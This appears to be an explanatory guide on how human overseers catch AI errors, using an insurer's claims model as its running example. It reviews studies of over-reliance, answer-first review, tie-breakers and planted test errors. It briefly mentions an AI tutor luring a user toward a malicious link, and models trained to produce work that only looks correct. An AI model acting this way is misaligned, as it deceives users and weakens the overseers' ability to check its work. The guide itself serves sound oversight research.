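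| What raters saw | Accuracy | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67% | 61.5% | 28.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 64.0% | 20.7% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 70% | about 45% | about 14% |

Each sentence had only two possible answers, so raters' catch rate is their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong. On the sentences the AI got right, their accuracy was 71.3% unaided and 79.3% with quotations, so the false rejection rates were 28.7% and 20.7%. Raters who didn't see the AI's verdict are counted as rejecting it if they reached a different answer. The 45% is calculated from that group's other two figures.

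Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but raters then caught far fewer of its mistakes. In signal-detection terms, the quotations raised raters' discrimination (d′) from 0.85 to 1.18. Adding the reasoning and verdict lowered it to about 0.95 and made raters much less willing to object.

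Over the 280 sentences, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict would miss about 18 more errors than unaided raters and reject about 25 fewer correct outputs. That is an improvement only if a missed error is less than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false rejection. Showing the reasoning and verdict is better than showing quotations alone only if a missed error is at most about half as harmful as a false rejection, a weighting few employers would accept.

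Showing raters the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The verdict alone did not significantly lower the catch rate, but this is weak evidence that it is safe to show, because some displays without a significant effect had estimated drops nearly as large as the drop for the verdict with confidence.

Showing raters two opposing outputs didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either, and accuracy was 65%. That display had twice as much text as the next longest, and raters may have stopped reading it.

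Jain and colleagues also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised the catch rate from 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still caught significantly fewer errors than unaided raters with the same bonus, so an employer can't rely on incentives to undo the effect of the display.

The quotations probably helped because they can be sound even when the verdict is wrong. If the insurer's model finds the line in the plumber's report that dates the leak, an overseer can use that line whatever the model concluded from it. But the model may leave out the line that matters. In the study, software checked that each quotation matched its source word for word, but such a check cannot find omissions, so the insurer should keep the whole file open beside the extracts.

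The benefit of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. Only the display with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, and one such result out of nine displays can easily be partly luck. The improvement also comes from sentences on which the AI's confidence was low. When its confidence was higher, some of the other displays did better, as one would expect when most of its verdicts are right.

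### How practice changed the results

A follow-up with 264 raters combined several people's answers to each sentence. When raters saw quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using those votes for the low-confidence sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided raters. Practice may explain part of the two-point gain, because the unaided votes came from the first round and earlier participants could join the follow-up.

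By the study's third wave, raters had clearly benefited from practice. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Raters who saw the full display of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate, at 70.0%. When the display left out the confidence score, accuracy did not differ significantly from unaided accuracy.

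A wrong verdict could reduce practised raters' accuracy more, since they could answer more of the sentences correctly by themselves. An employer that tests a screen on new staff may therefore choose one that makes them less accurate a year later. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as people improve, so employers have to keep adjusting it.

### Suggested answers and divided tasks

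*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* extends this work beyond fact-checking. It used 1,886 questions from nine datasets, with tasks ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI assistants. In one arrangement, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

On the 122 low-confidence test questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. There was no clear gain on the questions it got wrong (from 19.3% to 24.6%).

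The researchers call this pattern over-reliance, but it doesn't quite fit the usual definition. People's accuracy on the AI's mistakes didn't fall, so they weren't, on balance, giving up correct answers for wrong ones. Individual questions give clearer evidence of over-reliance. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, neither suggestion was right and most people went wrong after seeing them, although most unaided people had been right. Many of these questions were tedious, and people seem to have used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer quicker to check, for instance by pointing to the relevant part of a long text.

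In a second arrangement, the AI broke each question into parts, answered the parts it was confident about, asked people for the rest, and combined the answers. On average, a question had about nine parts, and people had to answer about two of them. This avoided the lopsided pattern, but the final answers were no more accurate than those of unaided people on either kind of question. The arrangement helped with questions that need several separate facts but failed completely on deception. In one case, an AI tutor had tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The AI split the case into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

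A checklist written by an insurer's model could omit the question that decides a claim. If it asks when the pipe burst and what the repair cost, but not whether the pipe burst at all, an overseer can complete it correctly and still approve a claim for a slow leak that the policy doesn't cover. People should write such questions themselves.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Hiding the verdict until the overseer has recorded her own answer helps because she has to examine the claim and then has an answer to defend. People favor an answer partly because they believe it is theirs, as the experiment with switched labels showed.

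An overseer who answers first also avoids using the model's answer as a starting point. People tend to adjust too little from a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. In four judge-adviser experiments, people moved their estimates toward advice even when the experimenters had told them it was useless. The effect was about the same for good and bad advice, and it remained after the researchers accounted for deliberate use of the advice. A warning on the screen is therefore unlikely to remove it. Answering first may not remove it either, since the people in these experiments had already made their own estimates, but it does record what the overseer thought before the model could influence her.

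Asking for an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, or designing a task so that people have to stop and think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "time-outs" before a diagnosis and rules that require doctors to name an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI compared with showing people explanations of its recommendations. Such explanations can themselves make people rely on AI more.

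*To Trust or to Think* found that people performed better with designs they trusted and liked less. According to the 2026 review of this work, too much interruption can also tire people and make them do worse. The performance benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Overseers who don't enjoy it may need the help more, but they could type any first answer just to reveal the model's. An employer can detect this by checking whether first answers are still about as accurate as they were during the overseers' training.

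Answering before seeing the AI's answer best protects an overseer from deferring to it when she is confident in her own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* examined 206 cases in which 27 people answered a visual puzzle and then saw a different answer from an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. At the top of the scale, the odds would be about a ninth of those at the bottom. When an overseer finds a claim hard and is unsure of her first answer, having given one may protect her little.

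The main drawback is the time it takes, because she has to work through every claim, including the many that the model gets right. She may also reject more correct outputs. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, when people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they kept their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. It makes sense to ask for a first answer only on types of claim where the model is weak, plus a random sample of the others.

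### Separate answers and a tie-breaker

If an overseer can't tell which of the model's answers to doubt, the employer can use a review process that doesn't require her to. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and the AI answer separately. If their answers agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who has seen neither answer, decides.

They compared it with ordinary AI advice on the same ten datasets. The tie-breaking arrangement was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average and between 0.2 and 6.6 points in each. But the gain came entirely from cases the AI had right:

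- When the AI was right, tie-breaking gave the right answer about 10 points more often than advice did, so it rejected fewer correct outputs.
- When the AI was wrong, tie-breaking gave the right answer about 12 points less often, so it caught fewer errors.

When the AI was right in a disagreement, tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, compared with the 34% reported earlier for people who received its advice. When it was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. A tie-breaker has no first answer to defend, and the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

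Tie-breaking was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Compared with advice, it would avoid about eight false rejections per 100 cases but miss about three more errors. It is therefore the better choice for an employer only if a missed error is less than about three times as harmful as a false rejection, not counting the second person's time.

That time is considerable, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, depending on the dataset. The comparison also somewhat favors tie-breaking, which uses two people on those cases, while the advice arrangement uses one. The researchers in these studies only simulated tie-breaking, by combining answers from people who had worked alone. A real tie-breaker who knows that a claim is in dispute might read it more carefully, or might guess what the model said.

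If a is the model's accuracy, h is each person's accuracy and all errors are independent, then

accuracy with a tie-breaker = a·h + h × [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The first term is the share of cases where the overseer and the model are both right. The expression in brackets is the share they disagree on, and the tie-breaker gets a fraction h of those right. For the 95% model and two 90% overseers, this gives an accuracy of 0.855 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 98.1%, compared with 95% for the model alone.

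This is optimistic, because disputed claims are usually harder than average. The model is right on 95 of the 140 disputes in 1,000 claims, so the tie-breaker has to be right on more than 68% of disputes to do better than approving everything. If an overseer responded to advice as people did in the ten datasets, she would settle about 68 of the 140 disputes correctly, so a tie-breaker would need to be right only about half the time to do better than advice.

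Advice can still lead to more accurate decisions than tie-breaking when people are good at telling right advice from wrong, or when the AI is much more accurate than people and they are willing to follow it. In 16 further comparisons where the AI explained its advice, tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in three. All three were about fake hotel reviews, where an unaided tie-breaker was little better than chance.

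The arrangement's accuracy depends heavily on the tie-breaker's skill. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by skill. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the arrangement was 6 to 17 points more accurate than advice, and the gain was largest when the first person was from the bottom third. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, it was 1 to 3 points less accurate than advice. An employer with a few excellent overseers should reserve them for settling disputes.

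### Several AI advisers

An employer might instead ask several models and show the overseer all their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 260 people who predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcomes of speed dates. Each person answered 50 questions, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for incomes, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dates. The number of advisers made no significant difference for reoffending, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

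What mattered more was whether the advisers agreed. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when they had disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Adopted correct advice: advisers unanimous | Adopted correct advice: advisers split | Resisted wrong advice: advisers unanimous | Resisted wrong advice: advisers split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
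| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because advisers that agree are more likely to be right. But people in this study resisted wrong advice at most about half as often when the panel was unanimous as when it was split. Models trained on similar data will sometimes make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes it harder to catch. The advisers in this study came from one set of models trained on the same 500 cases.

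Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter reduces the pressure to conform. With five advisers, one dissenter made people switch to the majority less often on two of the tasks. It is less clear that the dissenter helped people keep correct answers, because they resisted wrong advice more often with one dissenter than with none on the tasks about incomes and dates but less often on the one about reoffending, and none of these differences was significant. When the panel split three to two, people became less confident on two tasks, and their accuracy did not improve on any.

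More advisers also mean more reading, as each one came with its own explanation. An insurer with access to several models would probably do better to compare their answers first and send an overseer the claims on which their answers differ, without telling her what each model answered. This approach is untested here, but it would avoid giving her a unanimous answer to defer to.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

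An overseer should pass on claims that are too unclear for her to decide. Seeing the AI's verdict may make her less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this effect with 3,132 people. Participants answered six difficult questions about films, such as what color a cartoon turtle was, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

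In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, which is closest to most overseers' situation, and the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%.

People with AI access answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, those with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

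Payment helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they asked the AI less often and overruled it more. With the AI's answer on the screen, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. But people still declined to answer only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for paid participants who had no AI.

These results probably overstate the effect in real work. The AI was almost always wrong by design, participants had no way to learn this during the task, and the questions were trivial. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that is usually right, in which case participants would be partly justified in declining less often. Still, the results are a reason to offer "can't tell" as an answer before the AI's verdict appears, and to record how often overseers use it. If they use it less after a new model arrives,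 the claims may have become clearer, or overseers may have stopped noticing unclear ones.

### What each arrangement costs

The figures in the table come from different tasks, so they show the kind of cost to expect and not which arrangement is cheapest.

| Arrangement | Time | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations, no verdict | Much slower than working unaided | 21%, compared with 29% unaided (Jain and colleagues) |
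| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Also slower than working unaided | 14% (same study) |
| Two suggested answers | Two explanations to read per case | People were wrong on 39% of questions the AI had right, compared with 57% unaided |
| Own answer first, then advice | A full review of every case | About two thirds of the correct outputs that people had first disagreed with (Berger and colleagues) |
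| Separate answers and a tie-breaker | A full review, plus a second one for 22% to 49% of cases | About 10 points fewer than with advice |
| Three AI advisers | Three explanations to read per case | 35% to 57% of the correct advice that people had first disagreed with, compared with 41% to 64% for one adviser (not a significant difference) |

The insurer could combine several of these arrangements on its 200 slow-leak claims. The screen would show the relevant passages from the file, such as the plumber's dates and the wording of the exclusion, but no verdict. The overseer would answer "covered", "not covered" or "can't tell". If her answer differed from the model's, or she couldn't tell, the claim would go to a colleague who saw neither answer. The insurer should include all 200 claims. If the queue held only the 90 that the model marked as covered, overseers would soon realize that the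 model had marked them all that way.

Suppose the overseer and her colleague are each right on 82% of slow leaks, their errors and the model's are independent, and neither needs the "can't tell" option. About 63 claims would go to the colleague, which would cost about $1,900. Together they would catch about 28 of the model's 42 errors and reject about 5 correct outputs, leaving 19 wrong decisions. Under the simpler rule from the last section, the overseer keeps her own answer on "covered" decisions and follows the model on the rest. She would then catch about 30 errors but reject about 10 correct outputs, leaving 22 wrong decisions. At $2,000 each, avoiding the three or so extra wrong decisions is worth about $6,600.

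The plan is worthwhile only if the colleague is right on more than about 78% of the disputed claims, only slightly below the 82% assumed for slow leaks in general. Disputed claims are likely to be harder than most, so the insurer should assign them to its best overseers and check their decisions on a sample of claims with known answers before relying on the plan.

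## Testing a reliability statement and repeating the test in use

None of the experiments described so far involved this insurer's overseers, claims or model, so the insurer is still guessing that separate error rates for "covered" and "not covered" decisions will help its overseers catch errors. It can test this by giving different statements to different groups of overseers and comparing how many known errors each group catches.

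### Setting up the comparison

A test of two statements needs four groups, who all judge the same claims:

- overseers who read that the model is correct on 95% of claims
- overseers who read its error rate for each answer
- overseers who see the model's answers but read nothing about its reliability
- overseers who don't see the model's answers

The insurer should assign people at random. If team leaders chose, they might give the new statement to their most careful staff.

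Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, asked untrained people to search mammograms on which a simulated detection aid had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. A mild warning about the boxes made no difference. In the next experiment, half the participants read that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them, while the other half read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. When the box was in the wrong place, people who read the warning missed fewer cancers than people who read the encouragement. The experiment had no group that read neither statement, so the warning may have helped or the encouragement may have done harm.

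The unaided group shows how many errors overseers would catch if the model had no influence on them. Suppose unaided overseers reject 60% of the wrong answers and overseers who see the model's answers reject 45%. On balance, seeing the model's answers has then led a quarter of the overseers who would have rejected a wrong answer to accept it. Berger and colleagues made this comparison case by case for some of their datasets, and counted any case where people moved away from the AI's answer as zero acceptance. That can distort the average, so the insurer should compare totals instead.

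Every participant should see the same model outputs, preferably in an order matched across conditions. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) put participants in sets of four, one from each condition, and gave everyone in a set the tasks in the same random order. That way, tiredness or an unlucky run of hard cases affects every condition equally.

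The insurer also needs to know the right answers beforehand. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that trials in real clinics can't count missed cancers properly, because a radiologist who misses one doesn't know it.

Before the test starts, the insurer should write down the outcomes it will measure: the catch rate, the false rejection rate and the time per claim. It should also choose one main comparison. Four groups make six pairs, so three outcomes give 18 comparisons, and about one will look significant by chance.

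Extra review time costs little compared with a wrong decision. If an overseer costs $40 an hour, an extra minute per claim costs about $670 per 1,000 claims. At $2,000 per wrong decision, a statement that slows overseers by a minute per claim pays for itself if it helps them catch one more error in every 3,000 claims.

### How many overseers the test needs

Suppose the insurer wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives

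judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

Only judgments of wrong outputs count toward the 170. The formula also assumes that each judgment comes from a different person. Some overseers catch more errors than others, so ten judgments from one person carry less information than one each from ten people. The correction multiplies the 170 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. With ten wrong outputs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 323 judgments, or 33 people.

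The correlation makes a large difference. At 0.3, each group would need 63 people, so it is worth estimating from a pilot.

The test takes a long time when the model is 95% accurate, because an overseer has to review about 200 claims to see ten errors. The table assumes five minutes per claim.

| Wrong outputs per person | Claims per person | People per group | Claims reviewed per group | Hours per group |
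|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at the model's normal error rate | 40 | 94 | 3,760 | 313 |
| 5, at the normal rate | 100 | 48 | 4,800 | 400 |
| 10, at the normal rate | 200 | 33 | 6,600 | 550 |
| 10, with errors added until 1 in 4 outputs is wrong | 40 | 33 | 1,320 | 110 |

Without added errors, the test takes less total work if many people each judge a few outputs than if a few people each judge many. Adding errors cuts the time the same 33 people need to a fifth. Each person would also judge 30 correct outputs, which is enough to detect a fall in the false rejection rate from 20% to 10%.

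An insurer with only 20 overseers, split into two groups of ten, would have a good chance of detecting only a very large fall in the catch rate, from 60% to about 34%. Small teams should report the range of effects that fits their data. Even with 33 people per group, catch rates of 60% and 55% would fit anything from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 5, so an insurer could not conclude that the statement was harmless.

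### Choosing errors to plant

A planted error is a wrong output that the employer deliberately shows overseers. The catch rate for planted errors is informative only if they resemble the errors overseers would otherwise see.

Errors that staff invent are probably a poor substitute for the model's own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI-generated research, argues that AI errors may not look like human ones, and that training on human feedback pushes a model toward work that appears correct to the people judging it. The insurer should therefore reuse mistakes that the model made on real claims. At least some should come from a careful audit of randomly chosen claims, which will also turn up errors that overseers missed and so never reported.

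The measured catch rate also depends on the size of the planted errors, so an employer could nearly double it by planting bigger ones. In *EduPanel*, experts detected 29% of planted errors that were two points off on the rating scale, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

Some of the errors in the test should be omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, points out that a reviewer can check a false citation against the record, but nothing in a draft points to an authority that the tool missed. The reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. At the insurer, the model's summary of a plumber's report might omit the date of the leak. A test without omissions would provide little evidence of whether overseers still read the file.

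Planted errors must never reach a customer. The insurer's software should recognize test claims and stop the payment if an overseer approves one.

### Why planted errors make the stated figure false

If one output in four is wrong, the model is only 75% accurate during the test, although its stated accuracy is 95%. Overseers who notice will trust their own experience over the stated figure, as people did in the speed-dating experiments. They may also use the model less, as Anthis and colleagues found when they showed people more of an AI's mistakes. The test would then underestimate how much the 95% figure affects ordinary work.

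Telling overseers that the test contains extra errors would be honest but would also encourage them to look for errors. Withholding feedback until the end helps because overseers are then less sure how many mistakes they have seen. The insurer can also word the statement so that it stays true, for example, "On claims we audited in September, the model was right 95% of the time." It can ask overseers in advance to agree to occasional test claims, and explain the details after the test.

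This doesn't remove the larger problem, which is the prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### How rare errors affect detection

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the everyday work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a test case. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

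| | In everyday work (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in everyday work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. All 15 were therefore visible to someone looking for them.

The two settings differed in other ways, and the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, since no patient's treatment depended on their readings there. Their explanation is that people become less willing to report something they rarely see.

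People may also look less thoroughly. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image. The radiologists' results fit both explanations. By the formulas given earlier, their criterion was higher in everyday work (0.16, compared with −0.28) and their discrimination was lower (1.4, compared with 1.8). The difference in discrimination could be due to chance.

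How rare a problem is can also change which instructions work. Kunar and Watson tested their strong warning again with cancers in 10% of images instead of 50%. The warning no longer had a detectable effect on missed cancers, although it did reduce false alarms. With about 20 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. But an employer who had tested the warning only at 50% would have expected it to reduce missed cancers at 10% too, and it might not have.

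The problem is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but it also increased false alarms.

Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds stored pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images that screeners inspect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three purposes: the fake threats make targets less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measure how well they detect threats on the job. If an insurer uses planted errors for all three, the catch rate it measures is that of overseers whom the planted errors help keep alert. If it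 stops planting errors, the catch rate may drop without anyone noticing.

The insurer can run a short test and then a slow one. In the short test, it compares statements using 40 claims, ten of which are wrong. It should trust the differences between groups more than the catch rates, which are probably too high. It then uses the better statement in live work and plants one error in every 50 claims. This lowers the model's apparent accuracy only from 95% to about 93%. An overseer who reviews 40 claims a day would see ten planted errors in about two and a half weeks.

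### Who should take the test

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) shows how much results can differ between populations. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by their wing and tail shapes, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier aircraft, which people could check against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%.

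Those percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they also count trials on which the advice was right. On wrong-advice trials alone, the researchers' statistical model puts the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%. Even these seem to include trials on which a person had already made the AI's mistake and so had nothing to change. (The 516 trials counted for the cadets are about as many as all their easier trials with AI advice.)

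The catch rates were probably much further apart. In the practice round, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about chance. If their first answers in the main task were as accurate as in practice, cadets rejected roughly 69% of the wrong advice and the public 34%. About 25 points of that 35-point gap would come from cadets recognizing aircraft better, and only 10 from their giving up fewer correct answers.

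Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' resistance, but say they can't prove it. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had far more experience with AI. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but they couldn't separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of the year.

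The groups also responded differently to a description of the adviser's reliability. Cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that it was still being tested. The matched public sample hardly reacted, although the full sample of 9,000 adults did. An insurer that tested its reliability statements on young online workers might therefore conclude that the wording makes no difference, and later find that the wording changes its own overseers' decisions.

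Knocton and colleagues make a similar point about their mine-hunting study, whose participants were new to the task. They expect trained sonar operators to notice more of the system's errors. The insurer should test its own overseers if it has enough of them. Otherwise, it should at least check that the substitutes are about as accurate as the overseers when both work without the model.

### When the model gets better or worse

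A statement that works today may fail after the model's accuracy changes. The obvious hope is that overseers will notice the change and adjust.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested this with 80 people who judged whether images contained more orange or more blue. An automated assistant recommended an answer, and participants learned the right one after every image. The assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in six steps for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

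Neither group's trust followed the assistant's accuracy. People who began with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, even though they had seen its accuracy fall to chance. Their own accuracy also fell more steeply as the assistant got worse. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency. They didn't measure how often people followed wrong recommendations, but the assistant's decline should have affected people less if they had stopped relying on it.

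The insurer therefore can't expect overseers, who usually get less feedback, to warn it when the model gets worse, especially if they first used the model when it was at its best.

Showing the model's reasoning may not solve this. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an aid that gave accurate information on either 65% or 90% of tasks. They were told in words whether the aid was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable". Half saw only the aid's scores for each vehicle, and half also saw how it had calculated them. People who saw only the scores made worse use of correct advice when the aid was less reliable, and showing the calculations prevented this. But people who saw the calculations rejected only 65% of the wrong advice from the more reliable aid, compared with 76% from the less reliable one.

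The researchers suspect that people checked the calculations less when the aid was usually right. The evidence is modest, since the 11-point gap appeared only in a planned comparison within the fuller display, and reliability had no significant overall effect on rejections. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly reports that highly accurate automation makes people more likely to miss its failures, and that attempts to prevent this have had little success.

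An upgrade can therefore reduce missed errors by less than expected. Suppose a new version cuts the model's errors from 50 to 30 per 1,000 claims, but the overseers' catch rate falls from 60% to 45%. Missed errors fall only from 20 to about 17. If the catch rate dropped below a third, overseers would miss more errors than before the upgrade.

### When the overseers change

Overseers may also learn from the model. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, tested whether advice on one question improves people's first estimates on later ones. In one experiment, 160 students estimated distances between European capitals. After ten practice questions without advice, half received advice from the best of 76 earlier participants and half from the worst. The students were never told the true distances.

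The average error of students' first estimates fell from 62% to 34% with the best adviser and did not change significantly with the worst. Telling students their adviser's rank made no detectable difference. The researchers think students noticed when their estimates were generally higher or lower than the adviser's and adjusted. In the three experiments, this learning accounted for at least three quarters of the total benefit from good advice, and moving toward the advice on each question accounted for the rest.

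That is encouraging, but it may not apply to yes-or-no claims, where there is no scale to recalibrate. It could also weaken oversight, because an overseer who adopts the model's habits may become more accurate while making more of the same mistakes as the model, which leaves fewer disagreements to alert her to those mistakes. Schultze and colleagues did not test this.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 126 people try to work out which of six simulated ships was hunting or shadowing their own. People did eight rounds alone, 16 with an aid that highlighted the most likely ship, and two more alone. The aid was right 87% of the time and raised people's accuracy to 75%, but they agreed with it in 71% of the rounds in which it was wrong. After the aid was removed, they did significantly worse than they had at the start.

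The size of the decline is uncertain because there were only two rounds at the end. The researchers think that tracking the ships took up so much memory that people had little capacity left for learning. The results may also differ because Schultze and colleagues' students wrote down their own estimate before seeing any advice, while Patton and colleagues' participants saw the aid's choice partway through each round. If so, asking overseers to answer first would help preserve their skills as well as their independence.

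A simple comparison of catch rates before and after an announcement is hard to interpret because overseers' skills may have changed in the meantime. Raters in the fact-checking study became more accurate just from practice. The insurer should therefore include an unaided group each time it repeats the test.

### When to test again

The insurer should repeat the short test after any of these changes:

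- **A new model version.** *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that she can trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. An update makes the AI 3% more accurate overall but adds errors on those patients, so she now trusts it in the wrong place.
- **New types of claim**, such as the commercial buildings on which the insurer has not tested its model.
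- **A new screen, statement or review procedure**, or many new overseers.
- **A fall in the catch rate on planted errors.** If the team usually catches 30 of the 50 planted errors it sees each month, a month with 22 or fewer would happen by chance only once or twice in 100 months. (The chance is somewhat higher if a few people see most of the errors.)
- **A rise in the model's error rate** in random audits.

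The monthly figure should cover the whole team. An overseer who catches six of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so one month's results are not enough to judge her.

Planted errors also show whether the rest of the process works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers, and how long it takes to find and fix a problem. At the insurer, the equivalent of the first measure is the share of planted errors that get past every check, including the second reviewer, and would have led to a wrong payment.

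For errors that nobody planted, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording how serious each one is and whether people find it during review, after review or once the work is in use. If customer complaints reveal a growing share of the insurer's known errors, overseers are probably missing more of them.

Where the insurer has stopped reviewing claims, it needs enough audits to justify stopping. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple rule for how many. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit, the number of audited outputs, all free of errors, must be at least 3 divided by the limit. For a limit of 1%, that is 300 outputs.

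### Common faults in these tests

The insurer should record each judgment and its time, the order of the claims and which documents the overseer opened, because most faults will then show up in the data. In *Counting the Bandages*, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs when reviewers overrated the drafter, and in none otherwise. In all 16 cases where a wrong figure got through, the reviewer never looked up a line exposing the mistake. Reviewers corrected the mistake in all 20 reviews where they looked up such a line. But the prescribing study describes people who opened the relevant information and still missed the error.

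| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Overseers recognize the planted errors. | They catch far more planted errors than real ones found by audit. |
| Overseers did not read or remember the statement. | When asked afterward, the groups give similar figures for the model's accuracy. |
| Experience during the test overrides the statement. | The groups differ on early claims but not on later ones. |
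| The errors are too easy or too hard. | The unaided group catches nearly all of them, or almost none. |
| The answer key is wrong. | The most accurate overseers "miss" the same claim, with or without the model. |
| Overseers discuss the test. | Those who take it later catch more of the planted errors, and the groups become more alike. |
| Overseers are tired or rushing. | Time per claim and the catch rate both fall toward the end. |
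| A few people produce the result. | The difference disappears when the insurer leaves out one or two of them. |
| The rates use the wrong denominator. | Wrong outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected don't add up to 100% of the wrong outputs. |

A wrong answer key is easy to overlook because it affects every group. If one of ten "wrong" outputs is right, overseers who correctly accept it will lower their measured catch rate by ten percentage points. The comparison between statements may still be valid, but the insurer would underestimate how many errors its overseers catch. Two experienced people should therefore check each planted claim separately before the test begins.
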